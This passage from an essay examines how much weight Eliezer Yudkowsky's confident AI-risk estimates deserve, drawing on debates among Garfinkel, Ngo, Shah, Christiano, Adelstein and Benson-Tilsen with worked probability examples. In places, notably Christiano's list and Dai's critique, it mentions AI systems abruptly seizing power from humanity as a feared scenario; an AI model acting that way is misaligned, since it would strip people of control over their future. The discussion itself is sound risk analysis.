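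The bet has three years left to run. If Caplan wins, the result will count against anyone who was confident in 2017 that AI would kill us in the 2020s, but it will be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's main claim, which has no date and is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence.

### Right and still too sure

During the 2022 debate, one commenter cited Yudkowsky's views on quantum mechanics as further evidence of overconfidence. Quantum theory describes a particle as being in a mixture of states, but we see only one when we measure it. On some interpretations, measurement makes the mixture "collapse" to a single state, whereas on the many-worlds interpretation it never collapses. Instead, every outcome happens, and a different version of us sees each one.

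In the Sequences, Yudkowsky called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics "an obvious fact, if you have all your marbles lined up correctly". He wrote that the only question left was how long people would take to accept it. He used the case to teach a lesson about authority, since if he was right, even physicists could miss something obvious for decades.

The commenter cited Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing. Aaronson had enjoyed the essays and thought they got most of the technical material right, but he thought Yudkowsky was much too sure of the conclusion. He suggested that Yudkowsky might have missed a technical point about mixed states, which describe a system when information about it is incomplete.

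A former professional physicist who had designed atomic instruments disagreed. He found that Yudkowsky kept reaching the same conclusions as he did, even on subjects where the physics literature is a mess. He also rejected the idea that someone can be right but overconfident. If many-worlds is true, he argued, whoever said so most firmly deserves the most credit, just as someone who insists that 5 + 5 = 10 deserves more credit than someone who says it's probably 10. He pointed out that he was extremely confident that no God answers prayers, though he had read almost no theology.

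Bensinger agrees with Yudkowsky about many-worlds in a fairly minimal sense, but thought that a correct view could still be held with too much confidence. If someone said a coin was 99.9999999% certain to land heads, and it did, you would conclude that they were joking or didn't understand probability, rather than admire their foresight.

The commenter who had raised the subject offered some made-up numbers that show how this works. Say the evidence justifies 99.9% confidence in many-worlds, and Yudkowsky has 99.99999%. If many-worlds is true, his extra confidence earns him

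log₂(0.9999999 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0014 bits

compared with someone who stopped at 99.9%. If it's false, he loses

log₂(0.001 / 0.0000001) ≈ 13.3 bits

At the justified odds, he would be right 999 times in a thousand and gain a total of about 1.4 bits, then lose 13.3 bits the one time he was wrong. So on any single question, the overconfident person will nearly always score slightly higher. You can only detect his overconfidence by checking many of his claims, or by examining whether his reasons justify such high confidence.

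Christiano broadly shares Yudkowsky's view of many-worlds and thought about 99% confidence in it was defensible, though he would go somewhat lower himself. But Yudkowsky had compared many-worlds to the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Christiano thought this was a mistake. We can see the solar system, and would still know how it's arranged if all our theories of physics turned out to be wrong, whereas the case for other worlds depends on quantum theory being right about things nobody has observed. He also thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated how unusual his view was. Christiano's doctoral adviser seemed unsympathetic to many-worlds, but when Christiano asked why, the adviser objected mostly to the word "worlds".

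Nobody has a way to settle the question by experiment, so it can't be counted as a judgement Yudkowsky got right or wrong. He picked a view that many good physicists hold and understood it unusually well for an amateur, but he left too little room for being wrong in ways he hadn't thought of. If he has done the same with AI, the danger is real but 99.5% is too high. That error would also have larger consequences, because people make major life decisions based on AI risk but not on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

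### Bentham's Bulldog

In August 2023 Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, published a post called "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong". He left AI aside and used three subjects in philosophy to argue that people should trust Yudkowsky much less.

The main dispute was about consciousness. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no inner experience. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that because we can coherently conceive of such a creature, consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. Yudkowsky had attacked this argument by ridiculing the idea that consciousness has no effects. If it had none, it couldn't be what makes philosophers write books about it, which does seem absurd. Adelstein replied that the zombie argument doesn't require that idea, and that Chalmers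 had told Yudkowsky so in a comment years earlier.

Adelstein also criticized the decision theory that Yudkowsky developed with Soares. Under this theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it appears, including in the mind of anyone who has predicted what you will do. This has some attractive results, but critics object that it can require you to pick an option you can plainly see is worse for you, because people who pick such options tend to get better treatment from predictors. Adelstein's third criticism concerned Yudkowsky's confidence that most animals, including pigs, aren't conscious. He thought Yudkowsky had given far too little argument for a view that most specialists reject.

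Yudkowsky answered one substantive point and declined to address the rest. He objected that Adelstein's post opened with personal attacks before showing that he was wrong about anything, and said that he always shows the error first. Zack M. Davis, who had his own long quarrel with Yudkowsky, then wrote a post disputing that this was a real rule of good conduct. Davis has a point, since the order of the paragraphs doesn't affect whether Adelstein was right about zombies, though the title of Adelstein's post did not encourage calm discussion.

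The post had a score of 47 on the Effective Altruism Forum and −32 on LessWrong. The votes alone don't show the reason for the difference. LessWrong's readers may have been defending its founder, but they also know his arguments about zombies much better than the Forum's readers do, many of them agree with those arguments, and some probably disliked the post's tone.

All three cases are weak evidence about forecasting, because philosophers disagree about them and no event will prove anyone right. The zombie case is the most telling, because it suggests that Yudkowsky sometimes refutes a weaker position than his opponent holds and then considers the matter closed. Christiano noticed something similar in the quantum essays, where he thought Yudkowsky was mostly right about physics but often wrong about what other people believed. A reader could allow for this by trusting Yudkowsky's own arguments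 more than his accounts of why others are mistaken.

Adelstein later reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and again called its authors overconfident. His own estimate came from five steps, each of which has to go wrong. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it is then able to defeat us:

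0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

He described even this as insane, meaning that it's an appalling risk for the world to take.

Harms, replying for himself, thought the overconfidence charge applied at least as well to Adelstein, whose 2.6% is far below what most experts say. He partly blamed the method, arguing that people tend to choose moderate numbers for each step, so a long enough list will make anything look unlikely. They also forget other routes to the same result, such as an AI that obeys someone who wants to use it as a weapon. And they don't adjust enough for what they would learn from earlier failures. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, for example, the people in charge are probably not very good at this, and one should expect less of them at the next step.

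These objections to the 2.6% estimate are fair, but they don't justify an estimate of 99%, and Harms didn't claim that they do. He attributed Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism to their many years of looking for solutions and finding none, experience that a reader can't check. He also wrote that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as they are is probably "making an error", because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject after reading a single book.

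## Whether a forecasting record is the right measure

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident. But he downvoted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* and argued in the comments that Garfinkel had used the wrong measure, because someone can have a mixed forecasting record and still be one of the best people to listen to.

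### Ngo's objection

Ngo starts from the claim that original ideas about a very hard subject are rare and come from a handful of people. He thinks effective altruists miss this because of hindsight. Once someone has explained why a clever machine needn't share our values, the argument sounds obvious, and readers forget how badly they would have done at coming up with it and "how many dumb things we would have said in [Yudkowsky's] position".

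He calls a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He thinks most people whose records look cleaner than Yudkowsky's have hardly any record, because they never made big claims. Counting failures therefore rewards people for keeping quiet. It also favours people who report their all-things-considered views over someone who reports his inside view, and favouring them could start a deference cascade.

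The point about quiet people is good, and Garfinkel had been careful to make no claim about his own record. But the novelty of a field explains only why a pioneer makes mistakes, not why he makes them confidently. A pioneer knows the field is new and can express his uncertainty, for example by giving a technology a 20% chance of arriving within ten years.

Ngo also thinks that, because nobody has time to examine every idea, people should use other thinkers mainly to decide which ideas and arguments to take seriously, and worry less about copying their probabilities. On that basis he would defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, while correcting for overconfidence. Effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post.

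The community's movement toward Yudkowsky's view of AI is weaker evidence in his favor than it looks, because deference to him may have caused some of it. One commenter pointed out that his warning about AI has not yet been proved right or wrong. The community has only come to find it reasonable, which is usually less informative than the result of a prediction people can check.

Garfinkel replied that Ngo was confusing whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, which Garfinkel didn't dispute, with whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. Garfinkel thought that by 2022 hardly anyone in the community still needed persuading to take AI risk seriously. People needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%, and having invented the arguments doesn't make someone good at estimating it.

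### What a probability does to a decision

Rohin Shah thought Ngo's position suited researchers, whose job is to have ideas, better than people who must make decisions now. He asked whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI, what newcomers to alignment should read, and whether there should be an organization just to help Yudkowsky get more done.

Ngo doubted that exact probabilities mattered much even for these. If Yudkowsky's biggest claims were half as likely as he thinks, those he holds at 90% would turn out true 45% of the time, and he would score very badly as a forecaster. Under logarithmic scoring he would lose about 1.9 bits per claim on average, while someone who answered 50% to everything would lose one. But a grantmaker who relied on him would overrate a project by only a factor of two, and Ngo thought that estimates in alignment are so rough that this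 should rarely change the decision to fund it.

A third commenter objected that a factor of two is often decisive in nuclear policy, where a strategy that makes war less likely may also make it worse if it happens. When two large effects nearly cancel, halving one can change whether the strategy does more good than harm. Ngo, who hadn't thought much about nuclear policy, replied that people in alignment should avoid projects whose good and bad effects are that close in size.

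Shah answered that he and Yudkowsky differ by far more than a factor of two. Stopping a pandemic from wiping out humanity does lasting good only if AI doesn't wipe out humanity anyway. If p is the chance that AI does, the value of such work shrinks to 1 − p of what it would otherwise be:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Value left in preventing other extinctions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% |
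| 95% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% |

Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the probability of doom at 99.99%, which would cut the value of work such as preventing pandemics 10,000-fold. A probability of 50% would only halve it. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's probability was about 95%. He thought the higher figure was for doom "without miracles", which as he understood it assumed that none of Yudkowsky's claims was too pessimistic, and he considered it terrible practice to quote such a number. Bensinger also guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered figure was lower. Preventing pandemics is worth 500 times as much at 95% as at 99.99%, though most people would take both figures to mean "almost certainly".

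Shah's 10,000-fold cut applies only to someone who adopts Yudkowsky's number outright, though. Take a funder who gives Yudkowsky a deference weight of 0.3 and gives the rest to people who put the risk at 50%. The funder's chance that humanity survives AI is

0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.35

If Yudkowsky says 95% instead of 99.99%, the answer rises only to about 0.37. If the funder raises the weight on his estimate to 0.5 and he stays at 99.99%, the answer falls to 0.25. So for anyone who defers partially, his exact probability hardly matters once it is this high, as Ngo maintained, but the weight does, and Garfinkel was trying to change the weight.

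Ngo did a calculation of his own for the organization that would help Yudkowsky. He assumed its value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims behind his research. Say Yudkowsky thinks this is 90% likely, and Ngo and every other researcher think it is 10% likely. A funder who treats Yudkowsky as just one researcher among many values the project at about 0.1. Another funder halves Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence and then gives him 30% of the weight:

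0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

Even this very generous treatment only doubles the project's value.

Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". If supporters of a deworming charity are 70% sure it works and you are 50% sure, then by the same method you disagree about its value by a factor of only 1.4. The method also seems to imply that no charity could be much more than ten times as good as another that critics took seriously, which would leave little point in comparing charities.

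The trouble is that Ngo's calculation holds fixed how much the project would achieve if Yudkowsky were right, and people disagree about that too. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the risk by about ten percentage points with the right help, while the rest of the field, fully funded, could manage no more than 0.01. That is a thousandfold difference. Ngo thought these guesses were uncharitable. But if Yudkowsky valued success at 1,000 and everyone else valued it at 1, the second funder's sum would become

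0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 ≈ 135

which is more than a thousand times the first funder's 0.1. Shah is right that deference can change an estimate this much. It's also an alarming result, because it means that anyone on the panel can take over the average by claiming that enough is at stake.

### Dividing resources among worldviews

Ngo proposed working out a compromise between what each worldview recommends, instead of averaging. Someone with 30% of the weight would then direct about 30% of the money, however much he says is at stake. Open Philanthropy follows a similar practice, called worldview diversification, because it finds several quite different views of how to do good plausible and doesn't want to rely entirely on one.

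Ngo also worried that people who defer one question at a time will combine beliefs that don't belong together. Yudkowsky thinks the danger from AI is enormous and, as Ngo understands him, that more money would do very little about it. A funder who accepts Yudkowsky's view of the danger and an optimist's view of how much money helps will want to spend a huge amount, which neither of them recommends.

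Ngo compared his method to a parliament in which each worldview has votes and bargains for its highest priorities. Yudkowsky's worldview wouldn't be able to redirect all biosecurity funding, but it might win a share of the curriculum for the most promising new researchers. Ngo gave that worldview a 15% or 20% chance of being right, which is high for one person's picture of the future, and said there aren't many good ones. He admitted that nobody knows how to run such negotiations properly, and joked that they should defer to Yudkowsky on how to do it, since Yudkowsky was probably the person he most trusted on the theory of ideal cooperation.

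Shah thought this a reasonable way to defer, and agreed that most of his earlier calculations didn't apply to it. But he said the weights would still matter a great deal, because cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of your resources elsewhere. Ngo expected bargaining to soften the effect, since each worldview would give up things that mattered little to it. Shah replied that money and people are useful to all of them, and bargaining doesn't create more of either. When Ngo said that alignment didn't know how to use more money anyway, Shah gave the example of a weighted coin toss that decides whether a newcomer starts with Yudkowsky's readings or somebody else's. Raising Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20% would double the number of people who start with his, and many would probably keep the outlook they started with.

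Shah seems right about this. A method for sharing resources can limit the harm one overconfident person does, but somebody still has to decide how large each share should be.

### Judging people by their advice

Ngo would set the shares by asking how well things would have gone if someone like you had followed each person's past advice. Forecasts are only an indirect guide to this. He imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress, but only because he thinks everything is predetermined. This Kurzweil would forecast well but give useless advice. Someone who puts the chance of nanotechnology within ten years at 50% will also give much the same advice as someone who puts it at 90%, since both will tell you to prepare.

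Shah agreed that the results of past advice would be the best guide if anyone could measure them. He rated three measures out of ten, both for how easy they are to apply and for how well they predict the good a person's future advice will do:

| Measure | Ease of applying it | Link to future good |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 |
| Coherence of the person's worldview | 3 | 2 |
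| Results of past advice, had people followed it | 1 | 7 |

Shah would combine all three by intuition. He gave coherence a low score because popular science books are full of coherent worldviews that are wrong, and because nearly everyone we call an expert has a coherent one. Ngo gave it a 5, arguing that people who achieve a great deal often need a strong, coherent view. He gave good calibration only a 2, and a 1 if you already know whether the person's beliefs pointed in the right direction. In his experience, top experts are often badly calibrated even when they understand their field very well.

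These are two researchers' quick, untested guesses, but they help explain why people argue about forecasts so much. Forecasts are much easier to check than the alternatives, even though they aren't an especially good guide to whose advice to follow.

Ngo thought the results of Yudkowsky's advice were fairly easy to judge, because Yudkowsky got people to work on alignment much earlier than they otherwise would have. Shah agreed that Yudkowsky's effect was probably good on balance, but had heard machine learning researchers dismiss the subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". Shah thought that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell might have attracted many of the same people to the field, and that Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric might have led some of them to work on the wrong problems.

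Neither of them applied the test to Yudkowsky's earliest advice, which would score worse than his forecasts. In 1999 he wanted people to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, and later concluded this would have killed everyone. His advice from about 2003, to start working on alignment long before anyone needed it, looks very good. According to MIRI's own director, the research push it began in 2017 largely failed. So Yudkowsky's record is mixed on Ngo's measure too, though it improves sharply after his early twenties.

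Ngo set out the theory in full a month later, in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He conceded that in practice people will mostly judge worldviews by how accurate they have been, but asked them to remember that accuracy is an imperfect proxy for good advice. By this point he disagreed with Garfinkel much less than he had at first.

One reader thought the theory took entirely the wrong approach, because most worldviews contain strong claims about a few things and almost nothing about the rest, so you can usually combine the strong claims from each. Ngo replied that this fails in the cases that matter most. Yudkowsky's worldview strongly implies that known approaches to alignment won't work, while Christiano's implies that some version of them could, and nobody can combine those two claims. The two men might still give you nearly the same advice about what to do next.

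### Does being early earn deference?

One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought he was the best person in the world to listen to about advanced AI from about 2004 to 2014, and that he stayed in the top ten afterwards. The defender compared him to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before anyone else but also wrongly predicted that the Nazis would win the war. The defender later added that Bostrom had probably been slightly better than Yudkowsky over twenty years, and that anyone who defers to Yudkowsky should conclude "we're probably doomed" without putting the probability at 99%.

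Gwern Branwen went further, arguing that the research groups whose staff now doubt parts of Yudkowsky's story wouldn't exist without him. He described Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky "with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". He recalled that in the 1990s even people on the most alarmed mailing lists insisted that any advanced AI would automatically be kind. He thought critics who fault Yudkowsky because researchers have moved somewhat away from his views must also credit him for how many people moved towards those views from nothing.

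But Yudkowsky didn't reach all the key ideas first. Another commenter found a mailing list message from December 6, 1998, in which Bostrom answered Yudkowsky's argument that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be extremely intelligent without having any wish to act morally. This is the central idea behind Yudkowsky's later fears, and by his own account he didn't accept it until after 2000. In the same exchange, Bostrom wrote that the 150,000 people who die each day must be weighed against everyone who might ever live. Five years later he published a well-known paper on that theme.

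Bostrom and Yudkowsky borrowed from each other. One reader had assumed that Bostrom invented the terms in his chapter on how fast an AI might improve, and was surprised to find several of them in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. It seems fairest to say that the field had at least two founders, so anyone who gives extra weight to pioneers would have to divide it between them.

Garfinkel agreed that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference than other people, all else being equal. But he didn't think that the first person to take the COVID lab-leak theory seriously is now the best judge of whether it's true. He also gave Branwen the hypothetical example of someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but those estimates stayed much closer to zero than to 50%. The person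 who warned early was right to worry, and may have noticed things that others had missed. But Garfinkel thought that this person probably never had good enough evidence for 50%, and that the others' change of mind doesn't show otherwise.

The comparison fits Yudkowsky quite well. If someone who gave AI doom no chance moves to 20%, that counts in favour of a person who told them to worry, but they are still far from 99%.

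Another commenter thought that being early might even be a symptom of the bias Garfinkel suspected. Someone inclined to see doom everywhere will spend more time looking for it, and so will sometimes find a real danger that calmer people have overlooked. Say that alarmists find one 20% of the time and other equally clever people 10%. Learning that Yudkowsky found one should then double the odds you give to his being an alarmist, though it should also make you take the danger seriously. The commenter added that even the best individual judge usually does worse than the average of many good judges, so having the best record in the field would not justify giving Yudkowsky's view more weight than the rest of the field's combined.

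### Karnofsky's change of mind

Both sides cited Holden Karnofsky as evidence. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, in which he advised against donating to it. He suggested, among other things, that people could build AI as a tool that gives answers instead of an agent that pursues goals. A year later he was still unconvinced. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript of a meeting with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and others, records him telling them that he often complained to friends about their bad strategy, and then admitting, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why."

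Karnofsky later wrote a retrospective on how he changed his mind, which Branwen recounted in the 2022 debate. When Karnofsky first heard about the institute in 2007, he found its ideas interesting but not worth funding. He assumed that AI experts had good answers to them and hadn't bothered to write them down. After moving to San Francisco, he talked to the experts and found that they had hardly thought about the problem. He eventually gave up the tool idea too, and went on to oversee millions of dollars in grants to MIRI and other AI safety groups.

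Branwen saw this as a triumph for Yudkowsky. Another commenter who read the same retrospective thought Karnofsky would have been persuaded about four years sooner if someone else had been making the case. Karnofsky named Bostrom's book as the biggest influence on him, and found its message very similar to that of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but "more clearly and carefully stated". This suggests that MIRI had good arguments but presented them badly. The four-year estimate is a guess, because Bostrom might not have written the book without Yudkowsky.

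Garfinkel thought the story supported Branwen's account of how people came to worry about AI, but he didn't see why it meant anyone should now trust Yudkowsky's estimate more than that of Karnofsky, who had shown he could change his mind.

The story is also the best support for Ngo's view of what deference is for. Karnofsky lost years by trusting experts who turned out to have no answer. If he had let Yudkowsky persuade him in 2007 to spend a few weeks on the question, he might have discovered this much sooner, without having to accept any particular probability of doom. But by 2022, people who relied on Yudkowsky to tell them which questions to think about had already got most of the benefit. They still had to decide how worried to be, and Garfinkel's doubts about Yudkowsky's calibration fully apply to that decision.

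### Alice's missing good deeds

A commenter imagined an investigator listing the bad deeds of Alice, an admired woman. Before changing their mind about her, the commenter wanted to know how hard the investigator had looked, how many bad deeds they should have expected, and what good Alice had done.

How much a count of mistakes reveals about a thinker depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose a thorough search finds an average of five serious mistakes in a careful thinker's record and ten in a reckless thinker's. If such a search finds only two in Alice's record, she is probably careful. But if a quick search finds an average of one for a careful thinker and two for a reckless one, finding two in Alice's record is weak evidence that she is reckless. Garfinkel had read widely but used the first cases that came to mind, so it's hard to say whether his search was closer to the thorough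 one or the quick one.

Another commenter thought that the right reaction depends on how you saw Yudkowsky before. If you accepted only the arguments of his that convinced you, Garfinkel's list should change nothing. If you believed him even when his arguments didn't convince you, because you assumed he knew something you didn't, you should trust him less now. And if you thought he was wrong about everything, you should notice that his critic had to go back more than fifteen years for the clearest examples. Someone replied that this last point holds only if Yudkowsky has made plenty of checkable predictions since then, because otherwise the lack of recent failures means little.

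The commenter who had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a school essay was confident that they could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. Someone replied that this would be a good idea if they did it politely. Garfinkel's list shows that Yudkowsky has been badly wrong and overconfident, but until someone writes similar posts about Christiano, Karnofsky or Garfinkel himself, it doesn't show that he is worse than the people readers might trust instead.

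### Christiano's list

Bensinger thought that the visible quality of someone's reasoning matters at least as much as their record. People can't run simple experiments on superintelligence, so he argued that anyone who ignores the arguments throws away most of the evidence about whom to trust. Ngo recommended reading Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) instead of Garfinkel's post, and Garfinkel thought Christiano's post was more useful than his own.

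Christiano wrote it partly in reply to *AGI Ruin*. It begins with 19 points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky, followed by a longer list of disagreements. The agreements are not small. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity. Often he accepts one half of a claim and rejects the other:

| Subject | Christiano agrees that | But he thinks that |
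|---|---|---|
| Getting it right first time | The first critical attempt at alignment has to work | People can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures |
| Speed | AI could transform the world within years, perhaps months | AI will get better at improving itself gradually, and will speed up alignment research too |
| How it could happen | AI systems might seize power abruptly | Weaker AI systems will already have changed the world by the time one can easily overpower us |
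| Difficulty | No current plan is likely to work without many changes | MIRI's failures say little about how hard alignment is, because so few people have tried |

A reader of the table might trust Yudkowsky a good deal about the danger from AI and much less about how research makes progress, and a single deference weight can't capture that difference. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky has no special expertise on research, and notes that Yudkowsky lost a bet that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson.

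Christiano also calls Yudkowsky's claims overconfident at least five times. He bases this judgement mostly on present-day arguments about how AI systems learn, and doesn't rely on anything Yudkowsky wrote at twenty. That supports Garfinkel's main charge better than some of Garfinkel's own examples do. But even Christiano appeals to forecasts. He thinks that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, many would have been less accurate than those of people like Christiano, and he asks Yudkowsky to make some about the future.

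The list serves people who already know the subject. They can judge its claim that natural selection is a poor analogy for training AI and that breeding animals would be a better one. But Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so a newcomer learns that two experts differ and has to decide which one to trust. Garfinkel had written for such people, who have followed the debate a little and won't form a strong view of their own from two long posts. He thought they made up most of the community.

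It is also less gripping than *AGI Ruin*. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, kept agreeing with it but noticed that it lacked Yudkowsky's "rhetorical oomph" and felt a bit sad that *AGI Ruin* was getting more attention. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of the year's best posts, treats Christiano and Yudkowsky as the opposite poles of the field. Readers who see the debate that way may just defer to one of them.

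A newcomer can still learn something from the list without judging the technical claims. Christiano has argued with Yudkowsky for years and clearly has no particular wish to agree with him, so the 19 points they share have held up under an able critic's scrutiny. A newcomer has good reason to stay unsure about the points where they differ, including several that Yudkowsky relies on to get from a serious risk to near-certain doom.

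## How much influence one founder should have

A newcomer reading Christiano's list only has to decide what to believe, but a research community also has to divide up its attention, jobs and money. Usually nobody plans this division. It results from thousands of small choices about what to read first and whom to hire, so one founder can end up shaping much of a field's judgement without asking to.

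Suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and everyone else in the field puts it at 20%. If the founder's share of the weight is w, the group's average is

group estimate = w × 95 + (1 − w) × 20

| Founder's share | Group estimate |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 27.5% |
| Three tenths | 42.5% |
| Half | 57.5% |

Each extra tenth of weight given to the founder's estimate raises the group's probability of catastrophe by 7.5 percentage points. Increasing the weight from a tenth to a half takes the group from thinking catastrophe unlikely to thinking it more likely than not, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

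His real share of influence may also be larger than it looks. Suppose the others would have answered 10% if they had never heard of him, but each gave his view a weight of about 0.12 and so answered 20%. If the group then openly gives him a one-tenth share, its combined answer is 27.5%. It would have reached the same answer by starting from the others' original 10% and giving him a share of about a fifth.

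### The shares people have proposed

In his later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky's estimates should get no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers, or of a typical member of the Open Philanthropy team that studied such questions. He thought people could do better by giving a lot of weight to the average view among smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He called this "still far-from-optimal", because some of those people deserve more weight than others and the group may tend to overestimate the risk.

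The defender who put Yudkowsky among the ten best people to defer to would rather people thought for themselves than split their deference ten ways. But the defender wrote that anyone who did split it should include Yudkowsky and discount his confidence. The defender also thought that Yudkowsky doesn't listen to other people or understand their positions well, so readers should listen to his criticisms of their views but not defer to those criticisms. This is a bigger discount than it sounds, because much of the gap between 20% and 95% comes from Yudkowsky's judgment that everyone else's plans will fail.

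Bensinger objected to deference in general. He thought effective altruists were far too timid, and that when they did start something new, they did so too often because the movement's leaders had suggested it and too rarely because of their own picture of the world. Someone who agrees with him could think Yudkowsky deserves a large share of whatever deference remains and still want him to have little influence, because the total would be small.

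Some made-up numbers show how far apart these positions are. Everyone except the founder still says 20%.

| Arrangement | Founder's share | Figure he counts for | Group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight with twelve others | 1/13 | 95% | about 26% |
| One of ten, with his confidence marked down | 1/10 | 80% | 26% |
| Half of all deference, when people defer for a fifth of their view | 1/10 | 95% | 27.5% |

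The three arrangements come out within two points of each other, and even the 15% or 20% that Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview would only bring the group to between 31% and 35%. So the fierce argument over this can't have been mainly about the right number. Ngo said he replied so strongly because talk about deference is closely tied to status, and he feared readers would take only one message from Garfinkel's post, to "downweight this person". Garfinkel worried about people who already gave Yudkowsky far more than a tenth.

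Equal weighting also doesn't determine whom to count. If Soares is also one of the thirteen panelists and says 95%, the estimate rises from 26% to about 32%, and some of that rise may be double counting. A founder who hires people has more chances than a critic who works alone to have his view counted repeatedly.

### Naming the person you rely on

In November 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked at MIRI, posted *The problem of graceful deference* on LessWrong. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI, but thinks deferring to him did a lot of harm.

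The post begins with another subject, reprogenetics (ways of choosing or changing children's genes). When Benson-Tilsen brings it up, people often say that it's eugenics or that it will increase inequality. If he answers one objection, they look for another. He suspects that many of them have noticed that other people disapprove, haven't thought about it much, and don't want to risk taking an unpopular position. He thinks this is the right way to behave on most moral questions you haven't studied. But people feel they should have their own reasons, so they make some up. Anyone listening then hears many people give many reasons, even though most of them are copying a single judgement.

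He had done something similar. When people asked him in about 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he said that it could show what kinds of agents are possible and, eventually, how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and then mentioned that it seemed interesting and that he knew some mathematics. He still thinks the long explanation was true and useful, but it wasn't the main reason for his choice.

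Benson-Tilsen believes that Yudkowsky had several "founder effects" on the people trying to reduce the risk from AGI. One was that they put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI, which Benson-Tilsen calls social victory. He describes this mistake as a "distributed correlated failure", in which many people went wrong in the same way because they were all relying on the same person.

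A little arithmetic shows why this can be expensive even when the founder is the best judge available. Say ten teams each choose a research direction, and a team choosing for itself has a 10% chance of picking one that works. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If all ten teams follow a founder who is three times as good at choosing, their chance of success is 30%. Real teams would never be fully independent, and some directions need more than one team, but he would have to be much better than the others before it made sense for everyone to follow him.

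The post recommends that people be more open to approaches they wouldn't be good at or don't know how to evaluate, and that they admit when they are deferring, whether to Yudkowsky or to "the community". They can still defer, but if they say "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X", a critic can argue with Yudkowsky's reasons or check whether he believes X at all. Benson-Tilsen wanted the same for the belief that AGI would arrive within a decade, which he thought somewhat overconfident and less widely held than it seemed. If people named the thinkers they got it from, he could criticize those thinkers' arguments instead of attacking "an amorphous unaccountable ooze". AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the consensus may well have been right, even if it rested on only a few people's judgement.

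If people named whoever they defer to, it would help a lot with the counting problem. Outsiders who learned that forty people worked on decision theory because of one man would know to count them as roughly one opinion. But the forty would still be working on decision theory. The proposal would reduce misplaced effort only if critics then examined the founder's reasons, and if he or his followers changed course when the critics were right.

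One reader worried that people would admit to deference to avoid arguments. He thought it healthy for people to make the best case they can for what they're doing, even if something else originally persuaded them. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should usually give both the real cause of their belief and the best argument for it.

The programmer Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and AI risk on LessWrong for many years, had a more basic objection. He listed strategic mistakes that he said had looked obvious to him at the time:

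- Yudkowsky aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build it too.
- He thought a small team could win that race while also carrying the burden of making its AI safe.
- He expected faster progress than the problems allowed, even on decision theory, which remains unsolved.
- He wrote so confidently that people deferred to him too much, and he didn't push back on it explicitly.
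- He concentrated on AI systems seizing power and neglected other ways AI could go badly.

The fourth item is at least partly unfair, because Yudkowsky has written plainly against deference. But Dai's main point was that people who meant to spend their careers on AI risk could have used Yudkowsky's writings as background and then decided for themselves what to do. Dai thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic situation, but that people were wrong to trust him to choose a direction too.

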